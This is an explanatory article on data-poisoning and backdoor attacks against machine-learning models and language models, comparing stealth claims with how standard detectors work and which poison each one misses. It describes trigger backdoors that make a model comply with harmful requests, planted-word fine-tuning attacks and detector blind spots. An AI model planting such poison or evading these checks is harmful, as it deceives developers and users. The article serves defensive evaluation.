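# Testing whether data-poisoning attacks evade detection

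## What it means to call a poisoning attack stealthy

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model itself. This is possible because developers rarely write all of their own training data. They collect text and images from the public web, download datasets from open repositories and buy examples from contractors, often in quantities too large for anyone to read through.

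Researchers often call their new poisoning attacks stealthy. The word can refer to several claims of very different strength, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Ten poems in a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training for an already trained language model, usually on instructions paired with good responses. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 such pairs from 20 ordinary tasks, and an attacker has slipped in ten more. Each of the ten pairs a request for a poem on a given title with a competent poem that mentions Guatemala. After training, the model tends to mention Guatemala in the poems it writes for anyone, and does its other work as before. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200 variations of this experiment on 12 openly available models, using years, animals and personal names as well as places. Mentioning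 a country in a poem does little harm, but the same method could insert a brand name or a political message.

The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training data, here 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. The rate is different if it is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In a typical run, poisoned examples made up 1.8% of the tokens. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. Sun and colleagues measured it by giving each model 500 new requests for the targeted task and searching the outputs for the planted word. On the poem task, the average success rate across all models and variations was 38.8%, and the most effective variation exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models.

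A poisoning attack can succeed even at a low poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

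The poem attack activates whenever someone asks for a poem. A backdoor is more selective. It is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In a fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also included harmful requests that were followed by a trigger phrase and paired with compliant answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger phrase followed them. It also behaved normally when a phrase only resembled the trigger, so a tester who does not know the exact phrase is unlikely to find the backdoor by chance. Researchers have also used small patches of pixels, unusual sentence structures and dates as triggers.

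In image classification, where each training example is a picture with a label, the simplest backdoor attack adds the trigger to some pictures and changes their labels to the class the attacker wants. Anyone who looks at such a picture can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which removes that clue but can require more poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the attacker could change labels, and needed 1.5% when the labels had to stay correct.

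### Where a defender could notice

A detector is any procedure that flags examples, datasets, inputs or models as poisoned. Defenders can run one at four points, and they see something different at each. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) sorts the literature by the same four points.

| Point | What the defender can see | What a detector can flag | The ten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
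| Data before training | Every example with its label or response | Single examples, or the dataset | Ten poems that share a country |
| During training | The data, the changing weights, and how quickly the model learns each example | Single examples | Ten responses that the model may learn at an unusual pace |
| Finished model | Weights and outputs, or outputs alone; often no training data | The model | A model with a fondness for Guatemala, if someone thinks to ask it for poems |
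| Inputs at use | Each request as it arrives, and the model's answer | Single inputs | Ordinary requests; only the answers look odd |

The names of these stages can mislead. Papers on defences call a check on the data a "pre-training" defence because it comes before training, but in work on language models "pretraining" is the first and longest phase of training itself. The first two rows can also overlap. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), data filters often examine the internal representations that a trained model computes for each example, so the defender may have to train a model before judging the data. The same survey stresses that results depend on the defender's access to the training data, the model's internal activations, and a set of trusted examples. A company with all three has a much easier task than one that has downloaded a finished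 model.

Researchers have studied the downloader's position most. *MM-BD* (2022) describes the downloader as a user of the classifier who has no access to the training set. Such a user cannot search the training set for ten poems and has no reason to suspect poetry in particular. In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the finished model, 33% work during training, and less than 5% check the data before training. They think this neglects the earlier and more effective stages, because the attack has already succeeded by the time the model is finished.

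Checks on inputs while a model is in use have to keep up with the traffic, whereas a defender can take days to examine a dataset. However, *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that input checks may also identify who is trying to exploit the backdoor. This advantage applies only to attacks with a trigger that someone has to supply deliberately. In the poem example, innocent users who want a poem set off the planted behaviour.

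### Three claims under one word

Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect and others for a small poisoning rate, for unchanged performance on clean inputs or for correct labels. Sun and colleagues, for instance, call their attack stealthy because the planted words seldom leaked into other tasks and the models' scores on standard tests barely moved. Even among statements that do concern detection, there are three to keep apart:

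- Stealthy by design: the attacker built the poison to look normal.
- Missed by a named detector: somebody ran a particular detector, and it failed to flag the poison.
- Undetectable: no feasible detector could flag it.

The poems are designed to be stealthy. Sun and colleagues had one language model write each poisoned response and a second model score how naturally the planted word fitted in. They allowed up to three attempts and kept the best. They describe the resulting examples as "indistinguishable" from benign ones because there is no trigger to find. Someone who reads a single poem might well agree, but the poisoned examples are easier to spot in the dataset as a whole. The clean examples come from 20 tasks with 50 examples each, and none of those tasks is poetry, so the ten poisoned examples form a small twenty-first group. They all name the same country, and in the variations with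 one fixed word, that word is in capital letters. A short script that sorts the examples by task and counts recurring words should find them. A real dataset would be less neatly organized than this benchmark, but scoring the naturalness of one response at a time still wouldn't detect what the ten responses have in common.

Hiding an attack from one kind of inspection can make it easier to detect with another. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) notes that image attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more than attacks with visible ones when a defender examines the model's internal features.

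Suppose someone does run a detector on the poems, such as a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. Such filters catch triggers made of rare words or random characters. Fluent poems would probably pass, so a named detector would have missed them, but the word count would still find them. Fendley and colleagues report a real example. An attack by Yan and colleagues got past ONION, the detector that attack papers on language models test against most often. ONION looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent. A different defence, DeBITE, removes words that correlate strongly with one label, and it worked against the same attack. The poisoned text was about as fluent as ordinary text, but some of its words correlated unusually strongly with one label.

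In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) define a footprint as a measurable difference that poisoning leaves in inputs, internal features or weights. They measured the footprints of ten image attacks in all three places. Attacks with a small footprint in one place often had a large one elsewhere, and no family of attacks did best in all three. They also argue that nobody can observe ideal stealthiness directly, because no finite set of measurements, visual checks and defences covers every way to look for an attack. Evading any number of detectors therefore does not show that an attack is undetectable.

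That last claim needs a proof, and cryptography supplies a definition to prove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two training procedures, an honest one called Train and the attacker's, called Backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector A that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

|Pr[A flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[A flags a model from Train]| is negligible.

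The first probability is A's detection rate, the share of poisoned items it flags, and the second is its false-alarm rate, the share of clean items it flags. Under this definition, every feasible detector flags honest models about as often as backdoored ones, so its alarms carry no information about which models are backdoored. In the weaker, black-box version, A may only send the model inputs and read its outputs; in the white-box version, A also sees the architecture and all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts the same definition for neural networks.

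Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors exist. But the attacker in their proof is a dishonest trainer who plants no data, for example a contractor who tampers with the random numbers used in training or builds a digital-signature check into the model. They judge that data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier detectors had found statistical traces of poisoned examples. The theorem therefore doesn't support calling the ten poems undetectable.

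Another impossibility result, from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), does concern planted data. The researchers pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in some other picture. The paper also showed that a tennis ball has a similar effect with no tampering, because of the pictures ImageNet happens to contain. A detector that assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell a planted hat from a pattern that occurs naturally. Detection is still possible with an assumption, and the paper presents a detector that assumes the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model's predictions. It worked against a range of standard attacks. The poems raise the same difficulty. A script can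 find that ten of them mention Guatemala, but somebody has to decide whether they are an attack or the work of a contributor who grew up there.

### Detecting poison and removing its effect

Abad and colleagues distinguish three defence tasks: finding poisoned examples, checking whether a model contains a backdoor, and removing the backdoor. The first two are detection. A method that only removes an attack's effect is a repair method and can defeat the attack without flagging anything.

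A developer can weaken a poisoning attack without detecting it. In the poem experiment, Sun and colleagues trained their models to predict only the responses in the dataset. When they had the models predict the instructions as well, attack success fell substantially. A developer who happened to train this way would be largely protected and would never learn that the dataset was poisoned. Further training on clean data can have a similar effect. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The review by Fendley and colleagues describes other repair methods, including resetting part of the model's weights and translating inputs into Chinese and back to remove an odd sentence structure.

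Repair is sometimes possible even where detection is provably infeasible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares repair to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random numbers cancel, and no single question depends on the user's particular x and y. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never finds out which inputs were bad. The method relies on the structure of addition, and the corresponding proofs for machine learning require the true labels to lie close to a function with comparable structure, such as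 a linear function or a polynomial. Tasks such as writing poems are far from meeting that condition.

Repair results are therefore weak evidence about stealth. A repair may stop an attack whose poison nobody could have found, and an attack that survives every repair may still be easy to spot in the data. A developer who detects the ten poems can also delete them, warn others and ask who contributed them, whereas one who only repairs the model leaves them in the public dataset for others to download.

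## How the standard detectors work

To find poison rather than only weaken it, a developer must choose what to measure. Most detectors score training examples, inputs or models and flag any with an unusual score. The score is informative only if poison differs from clean data in the way the detector's designers expected, so every detector relies on an assumption about the attack.

The best-known detectors date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use them as baselines. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) includes a test with Neural Cleanse. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) draws on spectral signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code.

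### Looking for poison in a model's features

When a neural network classifies an image, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. In the later layers, images that the network treats alike have similar features. A trigger should show up there, because it predicts the attacker's label so well that training strengthens the network's response to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a detector:

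1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all examples with one label and record the features R(x) that a late layer computes for each.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ and find the direction v in which the features vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned. Do the same for the other labels, then train a new model from scratch.

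The score is the squared distance from the class average along v. Some papers use the same name for a different formula. *SCRUB-FL*, for example, leaves out the square. Without the square, poison can get either very high or very low scores, because the sign of v is arbitrary.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one test, they added 250 poisoned images to the bird class. The detector missed 57 of them, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. In most of their other tests, the detector missed fewer than ten. Applying the same calculation to raw pixels was not useful, because ordinary bird pictures differ from each other far more than a small mark changes any one of them.

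The method works only if poison causes the largest variation in its class. Suppose a share e of the class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts the average features of the poisoned images in one direction by d standard deviations of the clean images. This shift adds e(1 − e)d² to the class's variance in that direction. Let e be 2%, and let the clean images have a variance of 1 in that direction and at most 2 in any other.

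- A shift of 10 gives a variance of 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 100 = 2.96. This exceeds 2, so v points towards the poison. Poisoned images get scores of about 97 on average and clean ones about 1, and the detector finds the poison.
- A shift of 3 gives 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 9 = 1.18. Now v follows some natural variation, such as the brightness of the background, in which poisoned images look ordinary. The detector removes the top 3% of the class, and with it only about 3% of the poison.

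The break-even point is a shift of about 7.1. It rises as the poisoning rate falls. With 1% poison, even a shift of 10 gives a variance of only 1.99, which is still too small. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if d² is at least 6σ²/e, where d is the shift, e is the poisoning rate and σ² is the largest variance within either group. In this example, that condition requires a shift of about 24.5, but the method can succeed at much smaller shifts.

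The added variance is largest when half the class is poisoned, and it vanishes as the poisoned share e approaches 100%, because there are no clean examples left for the poison to stand out from. The ten Guatemala poems, for example, were the only poems in their fine-tuning set, so a defender who sorted the set by task and ran the detector on each group would not detect any poison among the poems. If poison makes up more than half of a class but not all of it, the class average lies closer to the poison, and the clean examples get the higher scores.

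Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also look for two groups within a class, but they divide the class directly. They train a model on the untrusted data, record the features from its last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example and run k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, here two. The algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a further check:

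- **Size.** Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 in the worst cases. In poisoned classes the small cluster was about as large as the share of poison.
- **Fit.** A silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It was higher for most poisoned classes, though two of the ten scored no higher than some clean ones.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and has it classify the examples in that cluster. If it mostly disagrees with their labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

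Chen and colleagues found reclassification to be the most reliable check. In one of their datasets, poisoned pictures of stop signs with a sticky note were labeled "speed limit", and a model trained without them classified many of them as stop signs. The check relies on the poison being mislabeled, so it would tend to miss the poison in a clean-label attack.

This method found almost all the poison in sets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The poisoned reviews were positive ones labelled "negative", with a made-up word added at the end. A summary of the smaller cluster listed that word among its main topics, next to "good" and "fun", so a person could see what was wrong. However, poison made up between 10% and 33% of the affected classes in these experiments. When poison is much rarer, the best split of a class into two clusters may be unrelated to it. *An Overview of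 Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example where poisoned and clean features do not separate well.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods, along with its own detector, on that kind of attack. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after the researchers removed the examples each detector flagged and retrained the model.

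| Poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 | No detector | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older detectors made the attack stronger. They removed mostly clean images, which left the class with a larger share of poisoned images.

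SPECTRE corrects the weakness in the worked example, where a natural variance of 2 hid a poisoned direction with a variance of 1.18. It rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The natural variance of 2 shrinks to 1, and the poisoned direction's 1.18 becomes the largest variance in the class. If both groups follow bell curves, the top 3% of scores would then contain roughly 70% of the poison, up from 3%.

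The defender does not know which images are clean, and so does not know how much the clean ones vary. If the defender measures the variance of the whole class, that includes the variation the poison added, and whitening removes it too. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that all directions then look equivalent, and the detector would find the poison only by luck. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of outliers cannot move far. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the detector found none of them with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

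A robust estimate needs many examples for every feature, and the network in these tests computed 4,096 features for only 5,000 images per class. Hayase and colleagues first reduce the features to a smaller number k of directions, which the algorithm chooses for each dataset. After whitening, they score each example h by

τ(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the whitened examples, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The number α sets how much the score concentrates on the directions that vary most. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches the spectral score along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, because poison can show up in several directions at once. In a test with 500 poisoned images, the top direction alone missed 118 of them and the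 mixed score missed none.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests. In the three tests with only 62 poisoned images each, spectral signatures removed none. But the researchers used information that a real defender would lack. They set each of the three detectors to remove 1.5 times as many images as were actually poisoned, and they specified which cluster the clustering method should search. The clustering method then removed images from that cluster at random, whereas Chen and colleagues would delete or relabel the whole cluster, so the comparison may understate what clustering can do.

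Rescaling doesn't help if poisoned and clean images have the same features. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poison in most of the class pairs tested, probably because the features hardly separated poisoned images from clean ones. Hayase and colleagues say researchers still need to compare different kinds of detector on this attack.

### Probing the model without its training data

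Someone who has only the finished model can test it on chosen inputs. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for the trigger this way, using the model and a set of correctly labelled images. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut to a particular label. Making a model classify an arbitrary picture as a cat normally takes large changes to the picture, but if the model has a backdoor that leads to "cat", a small patch is enough.

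For each label y, the detector looks for the smallest patch that sends almost every image to that label. A pattern Δ gives the patch its colours, and a mask m with values from 0 to 1 sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so that an image x becomes (1 − m)x + mΔ. The detector adjusts m and Δ step by step to minimize

loss(y, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + λ‖m‖₁.

The loss term is small when the model f predicts y for the altered images. The second term is the total size of the mask, and the detector adjusts that term's weight λ so that f still predicts y for more than 99% of the altered images.

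This produces one mask size s for every label. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, the detector computes an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by the constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose a model has five labels, with mask sizes of 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The label with the smallest mask has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask does not suggest a backdoor.

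In tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) interprets an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the model is backdoored. The index only measures how unusual one mask is among the masks of the same model, and in a model with many labels, some clean labels will exceed 2 by chance. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the detector flagged 23 clean labels along with the right one.

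A reconstructed patch can work without matching the attacker's trigger. In the four models that Wang and colleagues had backdoored with poisoned data, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In two models from an earlier attack that had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, the patch appeared elsewhere and was six to eleven times smaller. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports reconstructed patches that worked almost perfectly for classes nobody had poisoned. One of them, on CIFAR-10, looked like an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane", which is a normal response to a picture of an aeroplane and not a sign of a backdoor. The search can also get stuck in a poor solution and miss simple patches of the kind it was designed to find.

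Comparing labels works only if most of them are clean. If an attack redirects every class to another one, all the masks may be small and none will stand out. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* lists such attacks, and those whose trigger changes from input to input, as outside the scope of Neural Cleanse. The search is also slow because it has to run for every label. It took 5.2 hours for the face-recognition model on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by completing the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the rest.

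Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test each input as it arrives, without looking for the trigger itself. The detector makes several copies of the input, lays a different image over each and records the classes that the model predicts. If the input is an ordinary picture of a dog, the overlays confuse the model, and its predictions vary. If the input contains a trigger that remains effective under the overlays, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. A follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), measures this variation with Shannon entropy:

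H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of predictions that fall on each class. Predictions spread evenly over ten classes have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and predictions that all fall on one class have an entropy of 0. The detector flags inputs with low entropy. It needs only the model's outputs, so a company can use it on a model that it rents from someone else, although the model has to run once for every copy.

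STRIP works because a typical trigger has the same effect on any picture. But some backdoors activate only when the trigger appears on pictures of one particular class. STRIP's overlay can make the picture look less like that class, and the predictions may then vary as they would for a clean input. STRIP also cannot detect planted behaviour that needs no trigger, as with the ten poems.

### Reading the text

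Spectral signatures and activation clustering need class labels. Film reviews have them, but a typical set of instructions and responses does not, so the defender has to invent a grouping before running either method. Detectors that examine the text directly don't need these labels, and they usually don't require training a model on the suspect data.

A perplexity filter works from the probability that a language model gives each word, based on the words before it. For a text of N words,

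perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(word | earlier words)).

The filter flags texts with high perplexity, assuming that poison reads oddly. The formula averages over all words, so a few unlikely words raise perplexity less in a longer text. For example, ordinary words with an average −ln p of 3 give a perplexity of about 20. Adding two very unlikely words with a −ln p of 12 each raises perplexity to 90 in a sentence of ten ordinary words, but only to 22 in a passage of 200, which is well within the range of normal writing. ONION avoids some of this dilution because it tests one word at a time.

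Word-frequency filters count words and phrases without measuring fluency. Some flag those that occur more often than expected, and others, such as DeBITE, flag those that occur mostly with one label. The defender has to estimate the expected number, for example from another dataset or the rest of the same one. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary responses mentions Guatemala. In a set of 1,010 responses, the expected number is about 0.1, so the ten poems that mention it are about a hundred times as many as expected. This works because the poisoned examples share a word that is otherwise rare. If the trigger is an unusual sentence structure, there may be no such word, and the filter would have to count grammatical patterns instead.

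A defender can also use a language model to judge the examples. The judge receives an example with instructions on what to look for, such as wrong answers, hidden commands or harmful content, and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike the other detectors, it can use the meaning of the text. Souly and colleagues paired harmful requests with compliant answers in one experiment, and a judge could flag those answers without detecting the trigger phrase. The method assumes that something is wrong with a poisoned example when it is read alone. A judge would probably pass each of the Guatemala poems, since a language model had already helped select them for naturalness.

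A judge is more likely to notice the repetition if it reads many examples together or a list of recurring words. This is practical for 1,010 examples but takes a lot of computation for the billions of documents in a large pretraining set, where the defender would first have to decide which documents to group together. The judge must also assess the examples without following any instructions inside them, since the attacker could otherwise influence its verdict.

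### What each detector needs and misses

Some of these blind spots are built into the method, and no choice of threshold removes them.

| Detector | Stage it serves | Access it needs | Attacks it cannot see by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data, after a first round of training | All examples with labels, the model's features, an estimate of the poisoning rate | Poison that varies less than the clean data in its class; classes that are entirely poisoned |
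| Activation clustering | Training data, after a first round of training | All examples with labels, the model's features | Poison whose features mix with those of clean examples; with the size check, poison that forms half or more of a class |
| SPECTRE | Training data, after a first round of training | All examples with labels, the model's features, an estimate of the poisoning rate | Poison with the same features as clean examples; classes that are mostly or entirely poisoned |
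| Neural Cleanse | Finished model | The model's weights, some correctly labelled inputs | Triggers that cover much of the image or change with each input; attacks that target most labels |
| STRIP | Inputs at use | The model's outputs, images to lay over the input | Planted behaviour without a trigger; triggers that stop working under the overlay |
| Perplexity filter | Training data or inputs at use | The text, a separate language model | Fluent poison |
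| Word-frequency filter | Training data | The whole dataset, a basis for expected counts | Poison with no recurring word or phrase |
| Language model as judge | Training data or inputs at use | The text, a capable language model, instructions on what to look for | With one example at a time, poison that is visible only across examples |

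## What attack papers report in place of a detection test, and why

Every standard detector misses some kinds of poison, so a stealth claim is hard to assess without knowing which detectors were run. Some papers on new attacks name no detectors and instead report other measurements, such as a low poisoning rate or an unchanged benchmark score. These give some idea of who might overlook the attack, but they aren't detection rates.

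### What the usual substitutes measure

A low poisoning rate makes an attack harder to find by checking a random sample. A developer who reads 50 of the 1,010 examples in the Guatemala dataset has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten poems. At the rate that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, 0.00016%, someone who read 10,000 random passages would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

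A program can check every training example, and some detectors work even when very few are poisoned. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, tests a detector called CT. CT trains a model on the suspect images and on clean images with random labels. The random labels keep the model from learning what the classes look like, but it can still learn a trigger. If it predicts a suspect image's label correctly, that image is probably poisoned. The researchers tried CT on BadNets, an attack that puts a small visible patch on images and changes their labels. With 150 poisoned images among 50,000 (0.3%), CT found all 150 and flagged 222 clean images by mistake.

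Fendley and colleagues give a second reason for wanting a low poisoning rate: the attacker may control only a small part of the training data. A low rate is then useful evidence that the attack is feasible, but it doesn't show whether the attack evades detection.

Poisoned examples with correct labels would get past a reviewer who compares each example with its label, and past detectors that look for mismatches. Authors usually treat whether the labels are correct as a yes-or-no matter. To measure it, they would have to ask people to label the altered examples. According to Fendley and colleagues, authors instead limit the size of their changes, assuming that a change nobody notices cannot affect the right label. That assumption is reasonable for images but risky for text, where inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

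Small pixel changes would fool a person who looks at the pictures, but not necessarily a detector that examines the model's features.

For text, the counterpart is a naturalness score. Fendley and colleagues propose a general form for it, which they call input stealthiness:

IS = (1/n) Σ s(x),

where s(x) rates how natural a poisoned example x is, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of poisoned examples. A high score suggests that a person who reads one example at a time, or a perplexity filter, would miss the poison. But the formula takes no account of repetition across examples, such as the shared country in the Guatemala poems. It also leaves out the clean examples. An average of 0.8 could be reassuring for the attacker if clean text scores 0.8 too, and a giveaway if clean text scores 0.95.

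A buyer who runs standard benchmarks on a finished model would be satisfied if its accuracy were unchanged. Those benchmarks do not contain the trigger, so they cannot reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues use "covert" in this limited sense, to mean that a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger.

When an attack targets one task, authors may also report spillover, the share of answers on other tasks that show the planted behaviour. Low spillover means that people who use the model for other tasks are unlikely to notice anything. Defenders could not compute this figure, since they do not know which behaviour to count.

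### Two papers that ran no detector

Sun and colleagues call the attack in *PoisonForge* stealthy on the basis of spillover and benchmark scores. To measure spillover, they gave each poisoned model 500 requests from 50 other tasks and searched the answers for the planted word. The word appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and in none before fine-tuning. The paper's summary reports spillover "below 0.5%", but this is an average. Two of the 12 models averaged more than 1.3%, and the highest figure for a single variation was 6.6%.

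To get the benchmark scores, the researchers gave all 12 models three multiple-choice tests. Scores changed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and nearly half rose. The largest change, 3.4 points, was a gain. However, the researchers compared these scores with those of the same models before any fine-tuning, so each change combines the effects of the poison and the 1,000 ordinary examples. A model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone would have been a better baseline. They also ran these tests on only one variation, with the year 1997 planted five times in each poem.

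These measurements support another claim in the paper, that the attack is "effectively invisible to standard evaluation". Standard evaluation does not include writing poems, but a tester who asked for some might notice the attack quickly. In the most effective variation, 91.5% of one model's poems mentioned a year between 1970 and 2025.

The paper reports no test of a data filter or any other detector, and it leaves "defense evaluation" to future work. Sun and colleagues chose open-ended writing tasks because planted words in multiple-choice or mathematical answers would be conspicuous to filters and human readers. That is a reason to expect that some filters would miss the poems, but it is untested. The naturalness scores cannot substitute for a test, because the researchers set no minimum and did not report the final scores.

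A detection test would have been especially useful here, because the design choice that most improved the attack probably also makes it easier to detect. The attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases on average when each poisoned poem mentioned a fixed word five times, compared with 26.0% when it mentioned the word once. But a filter that counts words would also have five times as many mentions to find. Reporting a detection rate next to each success rate would show how much easier the attack becomes to detect as it becomes more successful.

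In *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues consider a different defender, a developer who watches accuracy during training. Many older poisoning attacks try to ruin the model, which then does well on its training images but badly on a separate validation set. The developer can see from this gap that something is wrong. He and colleagues instead alter the training images so that the model still works but is fragile. Its loss, a measure of its error, is low on each image but rises steeply when the image changes slightly. In one test on CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the test images lowered a clean model's accuracy from 89% to 80% and a poisoned model's from 75% to 45%.

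He and colleagues measure an attack's stealth by how close the poisoned model's accuracy is to a clean model's. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the difference was at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 it was larger. The accuracy of the model used in the noise experiment dropped from 89% to 75%, which a developer who knew the usual accuracy would notice. Five backdoor attacks that they ran on the same model for comparison left its accuracy at 83% to 87%, so by their own measure all five were stealthier on that model. The paper doesn't report training accuracy alongside these figures, although the developer is supposed to be watching the gap between training and validation accuracy.

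Their second argument is visual. The attack works when each pixel changes by at most 3 out of 255 brightness levels, and in the example images the changes are hard to see even when amplified five times. The paper again reports no results from a detector. It tests the attack against altered copies of the training images and against training methods that make models more robust, but these are repair methods.

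Some standard detectors look for an unusual minority of examples within a class. They would be of little use here because, in this attack's threat model, the attacker can alter the whole training set, which leaves no clean majority for comparison. A developer could still test the finished model on noisy images, as He and colleagues did to demonstrate the harm, but this would reveal only that the model is fragile, not why.

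### Nine stealth claims compared

Other papers do run detectors, but often only the kind that the attack was built to evade. Xu and colleagues give several examples from work on images. WaNet hides its trigger in a slight warp of the picture, and IAD varies the trigger from image to image. Both got past Neural Cleanse, but detectors that examine the model's features can find them. Adap-patch instead gives its poisoned images features similar to those of clean images, but a person can see the patches.

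The text attacks in the review by Fendley and colleagues are similarly uneven. Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as a trigger, Yan and colleagues used several words together, and You and colleagues used writing style. All three attacks evaded the detector ONION. CUBE, a detector that looks for unusual clusters in a language model's internal features, worked well against the style trigger but had almost no effect on the attack by Yan and colleagues.

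In the table, "untested" means the authors report no test against a detector. "Narrow" means the known tests cover only the kind of detector the attack was designed to evade, and "broad" means they include at least one other kind. Grond is Xu and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | Stealth claim | Evidence apart from detectors | Detectors run | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues (text) | The planted word stays within one task | Spillover, benchmark scores | None | Untested |
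| Deferred Poisoning, He and colleagues (images) | Accuracy looks normal and the changes are hard to see | Validation accuracy, enlarged images | None | Untested |
| WaNet (images) | People cannot see the trigger | A slight warp in place of a patch | Neural Cleanse and similar detectors missed it | Narrow |
| IAD (images) | The images share no fixed trigger | A trigger that varies from image to image | Neural Cleanse and similar detectors missed it | Narrow |
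| Adap-patch (images) | Poisoned and clean images have similar features | Overlapping features | Detectors that compare features | Narrow |
| Grond, Xu and colleagues (images) | Inputs, features and weights all look normal | Repair tests, measurements of neurons | Eight detectors, which mostly missed it | Broad |
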